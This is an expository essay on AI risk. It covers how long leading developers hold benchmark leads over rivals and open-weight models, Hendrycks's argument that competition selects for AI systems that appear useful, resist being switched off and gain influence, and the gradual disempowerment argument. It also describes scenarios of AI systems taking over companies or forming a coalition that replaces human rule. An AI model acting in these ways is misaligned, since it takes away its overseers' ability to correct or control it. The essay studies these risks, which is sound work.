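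Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage and that such leads were common, but he now thought that keeping one through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. He made an exception for a takeoff concentrated in one place, where he thought a company that did 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. The 30 per cent figure is a guess, but people can try to measure how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading company.

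### How close the developers are

In late 2026 the leading American companies were nearly level on general tests. In a late November blog post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz looked at the Intelligence Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first at its most expensive setting, but one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62.

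In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI examined how long each model had led its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models had led since then, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

These figures track individual models, and a model can lose first place to another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row, until late March 2025. That is about twice the longest lead of any single model since GPT-4.

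Time in first place also doesn't measure the size of a lead. Epoch counts any increase in its estimated score as a change of leader, even if the difference is not statistically significant. In its data through June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. A model could stay first for a year by a margin that small, or lose first place within weeks despite being far ahead of every competitor, because its own developer released a better one.

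The lag between proprietary models and open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, is one measure of how long a capability stays in a few hands. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores proprietary models already had. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also from late 2026, reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 47 for the same Kimi model and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The 18-point difference makes the gap look larger than the 93-day lag does.

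Both can be right, because a lag in time measures how long ago a leading model first reached the open model's current level, and the leading models have improved since. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an earlier version of the same index. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months before, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. This method also measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until somebody releases a better open model.

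In May 2026 Epoch AI avoided that problem by averaging the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May. It found that open-weight models were four months, or 8 points, behind. Its earlier average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap had not been closing. The four-month figure comes from a generous test that treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. Epoch thought its estimate might still be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks that their developers cannot practise on.

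The lag between open-weight and closed models was usually longer for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reported a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

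The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published its own comparison in July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

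AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind and the simulated network had nobody defending it. AISI also warned that open models might not repeat the jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The longer lag that Barry reported in October may partly reflect the April jumps, though his tests differed from AISI's.

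### What a four-month lag is worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. If ability doubles every *D* months and a rival trails by *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

Ability here has to be measured by something that can double, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day. Points on Epoch's index are unsuitable because nobody knows whether a model with 160 points is twice or a thousand times as capable as one with 80.

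| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage with a 4-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

Suppose company B is four months behind company A, and AI capability doubles every four months at both. A is then twice as capable as B. Now A hands its research over to its AI systems and begins to double every month. Four months later, B reaches the level at which A made this change, but A has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable. If B can now automate its research as well, both companies double every month and A remains 16 times as capable, although B is still four months behind.

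In this way, AI-driven research could restore a decisive lead in a close race, though theft or imitation would reduce that lead. If B stole A's method after two months and could use it immediately, A would remain about 5.7 times as capable as B.

Kokotajlo's retraction matters for the same calculation because the lag may not stay at four months. If most of the extra speed came from public research, the lag *L* would fall along with the doubling time *D*. If both fell from four months to one, the rival would still be behind by a factor of 2. The advantage grows only to the extent that the leader keeps the extra speed to itself.

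The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering. But the speed-up was not confined to one company for long. OpenAI's o1 took first place on 17 December 2024, and by the end of January 2025 Epoch was discussing how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, rivalled it at a thirtieth of the cost.

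Automated research might be easier to keep secret, since a company can use it without selling it. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported signs that AI was already helping people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later. The increase is large, but it concerns programming on one product, and writing more code does not necessarily make a model's abilities double sooner.

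### From capability to power

A system that is 16 times as capable does not give its owner 16 times as much power, because it may design a better weapon in a day, but somebody still has to get the materials, build the factory and test the result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an argument by two of its researchers, JS Denain and Anson Ho, that predictions of nanotechnology and other futuristic inventions often rely only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard they are to build. If building is the slow part, rivals have more time to catch up than the table suggests.

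The same capability is also more useful to some owners than to others. One person who replied to Kokotajlo in 2019 imagined a program extremely good at planning a nuclear war. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large arsenal would gain an advantage from it.

A rival that is behind can still do harm. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A rival with a weaker system can keep the leader from dominating it if it can do more damage than the leader is willing to accept.

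Cost matters as well, because a cheaper system can run in more copies. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek did not get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best available even when it was released. The extra attempts may not help if they all fail at the same step.

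### Where a decisive lead could still come from

Public test scores do not cover every model the companies have. Epoch noted that the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, profit or competition. Its data list Google DeepMind's mathematics system, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and without a score on the index. If companies held back more of their best models, the public scores could stay close while the real gap grew, and rivals would find it harder to copy models they could not use. This would resemble the stage in Kokotajlo's scenario when the leading companies go quiet.

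Computing power could also become more concentrated. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that this would matter beyond research, because if AI can do most or all labour, the amount of AI a country can run becomes a main source of economic power, much as the size of its workforce is today. According to the Tom's Hardware article, American officials had tried to control access to computing power by tightening the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to the chips.

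The article also described American companies' attempts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. By one estimate, these restrictions together could widen the lag of Chinese models from between three and six months to about nine, though DeepSeek was already moving to Chinese-made chips. With ability doubling every four months, a nine-month lag makes the leader nearly five times as capable.

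A state might therefore hold the lead. Christiano had agreed with Kokotajlo that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted it only for smaller actors such as companies. A government can tax a whole economy to pay for a secret project, which avoids the funding problem Christiano had raised. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every model at the top of its index had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. So the American lead over China has lasted much longer than any one company's lead.

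Kokotajlo thought Christiano's distinction between states and companies might not hold for long, because small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably one already taken over by its own AI systems, gaining control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

Several AI systems could also hold a decisive advantage together. By the time of his retraction, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible catastrophe was perhaps a version of the second half of Christiano's "What failure looks like", in which many automated systems fail people at once. He described it as a coup in which powerful AI systems join a new coalition that replaces the human order. A close race between companies would not prevent this, because no system would need to be far ahead of the others. The systems would need to cooperate and be stronger together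 than the people trying to stop them.

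## Competition as a reason to hand work and decisions to AI, 2023 to 2026

In a close race, several companies sell AI systems of similar ability, and other firms choose among them. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thought such a market would work much like natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he predicted that firms would hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with one another, and that the systems that spread furthest would have traits that harm people. Critch had compared this pressure to a control loop two years earlier. Hendrycks added the prediction about harmful traits and a test from biology for whether the pressure exists.

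### Natural selection outside biology

The test comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who named three conditions for natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks calls this retention, because ideas and products can pass on their features without having offspring.
3. Differential spread: some variants spread faster than others.

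None of these requires genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which differed from one another and improved on earlier versions. People switched from Internet Explorer to better browsers, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

AI systems also meet the conditions for natural selection. They vary because firms adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. One firm may tell its system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells it not to get caught. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Customers buy more of some systems than others.

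Hendrycks pointed out that meeting the conditions for selection proves little on its own, since musical genres and car designs also meet them. He thought the open question was how strong selection would be. He expected it to be strong if there were many different systems, firms or countries competed hard, and the systems changed quickly. A human generation takes decades, but AI systems that design their successors could go through many generations in minutes.

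### How a firm stops checking

Hendrycks told a story about how people would lose control. At first, a firm's staff check the AI's work carefully. After months in which no one finds a mistake, the firm drops the checks to save money. Its instructions also become vaguer. After a year of getting good advertisements from detailed descriptions, managers just ask for a new campaign like the successful ones. The AI needs more freedom to do such open-ended work, so the firm gives it a bank account, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do the same lose business.

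Hendrycks also imagined a happier scenario, in which one careful laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival. Its researchers' good intentions then shape nearly all the AI in the world. He thought this highly improbable, and the close race among developers in 2026 supports his view.

He expected several traits to spread. A system with looser rules has more options, so it will sometimes succeed where a stricter one fails. A system that only seems useful can sell as well as one that is, particularly when it knows more than the people judging it. Firms will keep a system longer if it is hard to switch off. A system that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep using it.

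Hendrycks called these traits selfish, but he did not mean that the systems intend harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. By that standard, an AI system that takes over somebody's job is selfish even if it has no concept of people. This makes the prediction easier to fulfil but less alarming, because much ordinary automation would count.

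In an appendix, Hendrycks compared his account with the older takeover story. He thought Bostrom's example of a machine obsessed with making paperclips would do badly in a world with many other AI systems without that obsession. He expected people to lose their position gradually, as a native species does when an invasive one spreads.

As evidence that competition was already eroding safety, he cited the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data, could do far more, and were much harder to understand. But researchers may have changed methods mainly because the older ones could not do the new tasks. If so, this history does not show people choosing a dangerous system because it was cheaper than a safe one that could do the same job.

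### Is it evolution or breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich objected that Lewontin's conditions also apply to dogs. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people decide which dogs breed, and for many breeds they have favoured meek and obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich argued that AI development resembled this kind of domestication. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that then competed.

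They thought Hendrycks had switched between two meanings of natural selection. In their view, he used the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection applies to AI, and then predicted selfish behaviour, which follows only from the narrow meaning, in which nobody does the choosing. They also pointed out that AI developers copy ideas from one another and make large changes on purpose, whereas evolution in the wild mostly works through small variations that parents pass to their offspring.

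Hendrycks argued that people carry out natural selection on AI systems when they choose among them to stay competitive. A careful developer can remove a harmful trait, but if the trait helps the system succeed, another developer may keep it and win the customers. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to replace it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

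Boudry and Friederich's objection is strong against the claim that AI systems will develop a drive for dominance. They noted that a deceptive system could get past its breeders only if it already had selfish aims to hide, so deception cannot explain where those aims came from. The objection gives much less reason to think that firms will keep control, because managers can deliberately give up oversight through a series of decisions that each make business sense, and that is enough for a multipolar failure. Boudry and Friederich also warned that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible.

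Boudry and Friederich also agreed with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They expected selection to favour dangerous traits in that case, much as domestic animals go feral when people no longer control their breeding.

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how close AI was to evolving outside human control. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in the open without people directing it. Boudry welcomed the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but thought they had overstated how close the ecosystem scenario was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that scientific uncertainty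 is no reason to postpone affordable precautions against serious or irreversible damage. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh called for a measurable way for regulators to tell when a system had become able to evolve.

### An invented example of two kinds of firm

A made-up economy shows how quickly competition could remove oversight. Firms that keep full human oversight of their AI start with 90 per cent of output, and their output grows by 10 per cent a year. The remaining firms have cut oversight and grow faster. The careful firms start with nine times as much output, so the number of years until the two groups are equal is

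ln(9) / ln((1 + *g*) / 1.10)

where *g* is the growth rate of the firms that cut oversight. The table also gives the share of profit that oversight would have to cost to produce each gap, if every firm reinvested all its profit and grew in proportion to what it reinvested.

| Growth of firms that cut oversight | Years until the groups are equal | Share of profit that oversight costs |
|---|---|---|
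| 11 per cent | About 243 | 9 per cent |
| 15 per cent | About 49 | 33 per cent |
| 20 per cent | About 25 | 50 per cent |
| 30 per cent | About 13 | 67 per cent |

The careful firms do not shrink in any of these cases. After 49 years, they produce about 110 times as much as at the start, although they have lost their majority.

The example leaves out imitation, which Hendrycks expected to be common. Suppose the careful firms grow by 10 per cent a year and the others by 15 per cent, and each year 5 per cent of the careful firms' output moves to the other group because their managers drop oversight too. The two groups then have equal output after about nine years instead of 49.

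The Price equation, a general formula for selection that Hendrycks relied on, separates the two effects:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for output from firms that have cut oversight and 0 for the rest, so its average, *z̄*, is the share of output without full oversight. The growth factor *w* is 1.15 for firms that have cut oversight and 1.10 for the others. In the first year, the first term, the effect of faster growth, raises the share by about 0.4 percentage points, and the second, the effect of firms changing their practice through imitation, raises it by about 4.5.

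In this example, most of the change comes from managers' decisions, so it looks more like the breeding Boudry and Friederich describe than evolution in the wild. But managers would have little reason to copy the other firms unless cutting oversight were profitable, so both effects depend on what oversight costs. If it costs almost nothing, the careful firms could keep their lead for centuries. If it prevents expensive mistakes, they could grow faster than the others.

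### Evidence on what oversight costs

Boudry and Friederich used the history of aviation to show that safety can be profitable. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

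Nuclear power, their second example, is more mixed. It has become one of the safest sources of energy, but some analysts think that excessive safety rules have significantly slowed its growth. Regulators can therefore keep oversight in place even when it greatly slows an industry's growth. That oversight would protect people only if it also applied to the industry's competitors.

AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear power or aviation. Boudry and Friederich acknowledged that a reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system has many more uses and its designers understand it less well. Customers also may not notice that a firm has stopped checking its AI's decisions, whereas a plane crash is obvious.

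Data on current firms give only indirect evidence. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported a survey of 1,719 participants that the consulting firm McKinsey ran from 4 May to 8 June. The 6 per cent of respondents classed as "high performers" credited AI with at least 5 per cent of their organisation's earnings and called its value significant. Their organisations were more likely than others to have decided when a person must check an AI system's output, and to be working to prevent unauthorised actions by AI.

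The organisations that gained most from AI generally did not do so by ignoring oversight. But there were only 92 of them, they reported their own results, and richer organisations may be able to afford more rules. When a company decides which work a person must check, it also decides which work can go unchecked.

Oversight also takes up employees' time and attention. In the same survey, 47 per cent of middle managers and individual contributors reported at least one bad effect of AI on their work, such as mental fatigue or feeling overwhelmed by the amount it produces, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. The people who decide how much checking to do may therefore feel less of its burden than those who do it, though the survey did not separate strain caused by checking AI's work from strain with other causes.

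Executives' forecasts suggest that competition over AI is still weak. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who on average expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years. If firms without oversight gained the full 1.4 per cent as extra output and careful firms gained nothing, the two groups in the invented example would take about 470 years to become equal. But the forecast is an average, and some industries may change much faster. It also covers only the AI that executives expected to have and how they expected to use it, which may not include running a firm without supervision.

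Some customers prefer human work, as a reviewer of Critch's Production Web had suggested they might. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 14 per cent were earning money by fixing what AI had produced.

### How many firms use AI

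A firm uses AI when an employee asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a customer. It delegates a decision when the AI chooses which customers get a refund and nobody approves each one. It cannot take the decision back if it no longer has staff who can do the job, or if it would go out of business while training new ones. Most of the available figures measure AI use rather than delegation.

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026), the data represent all US businesses with employees, except farms. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, so a company that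 used AI only for its accounts could answer yes.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the share of businesses with at least 250 employees that reported using AI over six surveys at a time. The share was about 12 per cent in September 2025, under the old question wording. Under the new wording, it was about 30 per cent in February 2026 and 40.7 per cent in early October. The first jump is partly due to the change in wording, but the rise from 30 to 40.7 per cent is a real increase in reported use.

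AI use varied by firm size. In October, 33.5 per cent of businesses with 100 to 249 employees reported using AI, compared with between 21 and 24 per cent in every group with fewer than 50. Businesses with one to four employees reported slightly more use than those with five to 19.

On 19 October, the Bureau changed its wording again because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new question defines the term as what was formerly called AI, and each business answers only once every twelve weeks. Some businesses may still misunderstand the question, so a sudden change in the results from November onwards could come from the wording.

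Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms in the four countries they studied were actively using AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported on an August survey by the bank Goldman Sachs, in which 86 per cent of 2,473 people who had completed its training programme for small-business owners used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024. People who choose to take a business course are probably more interested in new technology than other owners, and the Census Bureau asks only about use in the previous two weeks.

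AI use can also be common but limited. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 18 per cent of the owners who used AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### How much firms delegate

McKinsey's questions about AI agents come closer to measuring delegation. Tinkoff and colleagues defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a job on their own. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

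The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reported on a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners. Of those who used AI, 86 per cent used chatbots and 18 per cent used agents.

Programming is one of the areas where delegation has gone furthest. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents were scaling up coding agents, rising to 31 per cent in the largest organisations. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build the same functions itself with these tools. Such a firm no longer needs the software supplier, but it may need the coding agents to maintain what they wrote, particularly if no employee understands the program.

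These surveys don't show whether agents need a person's approval to act. An organisation can run thousands of agents that stop for permission at every important step, or a single agent that transfers money without asking. Among the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, 74 per cent had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Many may never have written one, so the figure doesn't show that they removed safeguards to beat their competitors.

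In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as in 2025, even though more organisations were scaling it up. This counts against the idea that firms already have to delegate to AI to survive, but competition could also keep earnings flat. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by the same amount, they may all have to lower their prices, and a firm that did not use it would lose money.

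PYMNTS reported that 68 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses that used AI frequently had higher revenue in 2025, against 37 per cent of those that rarely or never used it. This fits Hendrycks's third condition if the trait is AI use. But successful firms may also have more money and time to try new tools, and PYMNTS warned that the link does not show cause. The comparison also leaves out oversight, so it cannot show whether firms that check AI's work less grow more.

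### Jobs and the cost of going back

A firm that still employs people who can do the work can take it back from an AI system. Firms that need workers also have to give some weight to what those workers want, an influence that writers in 2025 called implicit alignment.

Most firms had not cut many jobs by 2026. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14 per cent reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so the difference did not come from asking different people. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of owners who used AI had seen no change in their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5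 per cent had added some.

Expectations of job cuts have nevertheless risen. In the 2026 McKinsey survey, 39 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected a cut of 0.7 per cent over three years, while employees expected an increase of 0.5 per cent. Executives have more influence over hiring, so their forecast probably deserves more weight, but McKinsey's respondents have overestimated cuts once before.

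Firms can also lose skills without dismissing anyone. According to PYMNTS, 26 per cent of small and medium-sized businesses had responded to AI by skipping a full-time hire, ending a contract, cutting hours or laying somebody off, and they were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to make a layoff. A firm that stops hiring beginners keeps its experienced staff for now, but in ten years it may have nobody trained to replace them.

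Few firms seem to depend on AI so much that they couldn't give it up. Of the owners who used AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 73 per cent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, so many could stop quickly. Large organisations that have rebuilt their work around AI would find this harder. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned how they worked because of AI, up from 55 per cent in 2025. A quarter of other respondents said the same.

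Many small firms that use AI already expect limits on it to hurt them. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarised a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce in which 78 per cent of small firms using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, and 75 per cent said it would reduce their profits. The Chamber lobbies for business and has an interest in showing that restrictions are costly. The survey also measured what firms expect to lose without access, not whether they could work without AI. But competition can keep firms using AI even if they are able to stop. A government that wanted them to restore human oversight would have to persuade or compel owners who expect to lose money, which the regulators in Critch's scenario failed to do.

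## January 2025: the gradual disempowerment argument

A government can make firms restore human oversight, but only if it still has a reason to side with the people who want it. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove much of that reason. They described how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, gradually and in the end irreversibly, as AI replaces them in each. Krueger had written the ARCHES agenda with Critch five years earlier.

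The argument does not require any AI system to plot against people or improve suddenly, which makes the outcome harder to picture than a takeover. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that it may be hard to imagine people letting this happen when the AI systems are not actively deceiving them.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues used "alignment" for whole economies and governments as well as for AI systems. Their argument has six claims:

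1. Large social systems such as economies and governments give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep the systems that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to work.
3. If the systems need people less, both of these influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
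4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth claims describe separate routes to harm. The third requires AI to replace people on a large scale, so evidence about jobs is much more directly relevant to it than to the fourth. Under the fourth, a company that profits from an addictive product could use AI to make it more addictive without dismissing any employees.

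In support of their first claim, Kulveit and colleagues observed that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and that regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They did not say that existing institutions are just, and pointed out that markets still support human trafficking and that states have committed genocide.

### Steering a system and being needed by it

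People exercise explicit control when they deliberately use votes, boycotts, strikes and donations to change what an institution does. Implicit alignment is an institution's tendency to serve human interests because it cannot run without people. In a dictatorship, for example, people have no meaningful vote, but the dictator still needs police officers who will follow orders and workers who will turn up.

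Explicit control often depends on implicit alignment. A strike is a form of explicit control, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. If machines can do their jobs, the workers still have the right to strike, but striking would achieve much less. This is the reason for the third claim, that both kinds of influence would weaken together. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a large society that could do without its people.

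Being needed does not always protect people. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and controlled them with violence. Being needed gives workers influence to the extent that they can refuse to work, or that mistreating them makes their work worse. The argument is therefore strongest for societies where people can already refuse, which also have the most to lose.

### The economy: workers who are also customers

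Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent for more than a century. People therefore do most of the work and decide what most of it is for. Kulveit and colleagues gave the example of a customer who can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and who can pay for it because he or she earns money too.

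Earlier inventions made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved on to work that machines could not do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, thought AI might do both. Most income would then no longer go to workers, who would have less to spend unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale. Firms and shoppers might also let AI choose suppliers, investments, staff and products, so people could lose influence over spending even if they still had money.

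They gave four reasons why firms would go along with this:

1. Competitive pressure: the effect that Critch and Hendrycks had already described.
2. Differences in scale: a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, while a human expert takes years to train.
3. Gaps in the law: employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards, payroll contributions and income tax, while few equivalent rules or costs apply to AI.
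4. Anticipatory disinvestment: when people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training workers for it and students stop learning it.

The last of these can make a forecast come true. If nobody trains as a translator because people expect AI to translate everything soon, firms will have to use AI even if it turns out worse than expected. The small businesses that had responded to AI by skipping a hire may be an early sign of this, though a firm can skip a hire for many reasons.

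Rising wages would not disprove the argument. Kulveit and colleagues included a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes that these tasks run out, and wages might not collapse if some valuable tasks always needed people.

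People can direct a smaller share of the economy while receiving more from it. In an invented example, labour's share is 60 per cent of GDP, consumer spending is 70 per cent, and households spend nine-tenths of their wages. Wages then pay for 54 of the 70 points of consumer spending, and other income pays for the remaining 16. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent and other income still pays for 16 points, consumer spending falls to 25 per cent of GDP. But if the economy has grown tenfold in the meantime, households buy about 3.6 times as much as before.

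Kulveit and colleagues used the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people stay well off, perhaps through stocks, welfare payments or a universal basic income, while their share of influence shrinks. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands or has any use for.

Absolute disempowerment means that people cannot meet even their basic needs. In the invented example, it could begin if AI-run firms bid up land and energy prices until food and housing cost more than 3.6 times as much relative to other goods, so that households could afford less of both than they can now. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because people would be a small and unprofitable market. Entertainment and mood-altering drugs might remain cheap, since AI would make them easy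 to design. Kulveit and colleagues compared people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

The argument that people could go hungry in a rich economy depends on something other than people controlling the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues suggested that AI systems might come to hold power in practice, and that some might even own themselves, an idea they took from Alexander's essay on the ascended economy. They also cited Millidge's point that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since the entrepreneurs were also people, the example shows that owning property may not keep a particular group in power, but it leaves open whether humans as a whole could lose out.

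### Culture: ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treated culture as a population of beliefs, customs, stories, songs and the like that spread at different rates, much as Hendrycks had treated AI systems.

Until now, ideas have depended on people to survive and spread. Some, such as a recipe or a good way of settling quarrels, helped the communities that used them and spread as those communities did well. Others spread by force or by exploiting psychological weaknesses. But when an idea badly damaged a community, that community tended to lose out to its neighbours and the idea often disappeared with it, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be.

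AI could weaken the limit by making cultural works, choosing who sees them, and consuming them, as when one system reads what another has written. If AI did most of each, an idea could spread because machines process it easily or because it benefits the systems that pass it on, and its effect on people would matter much less.

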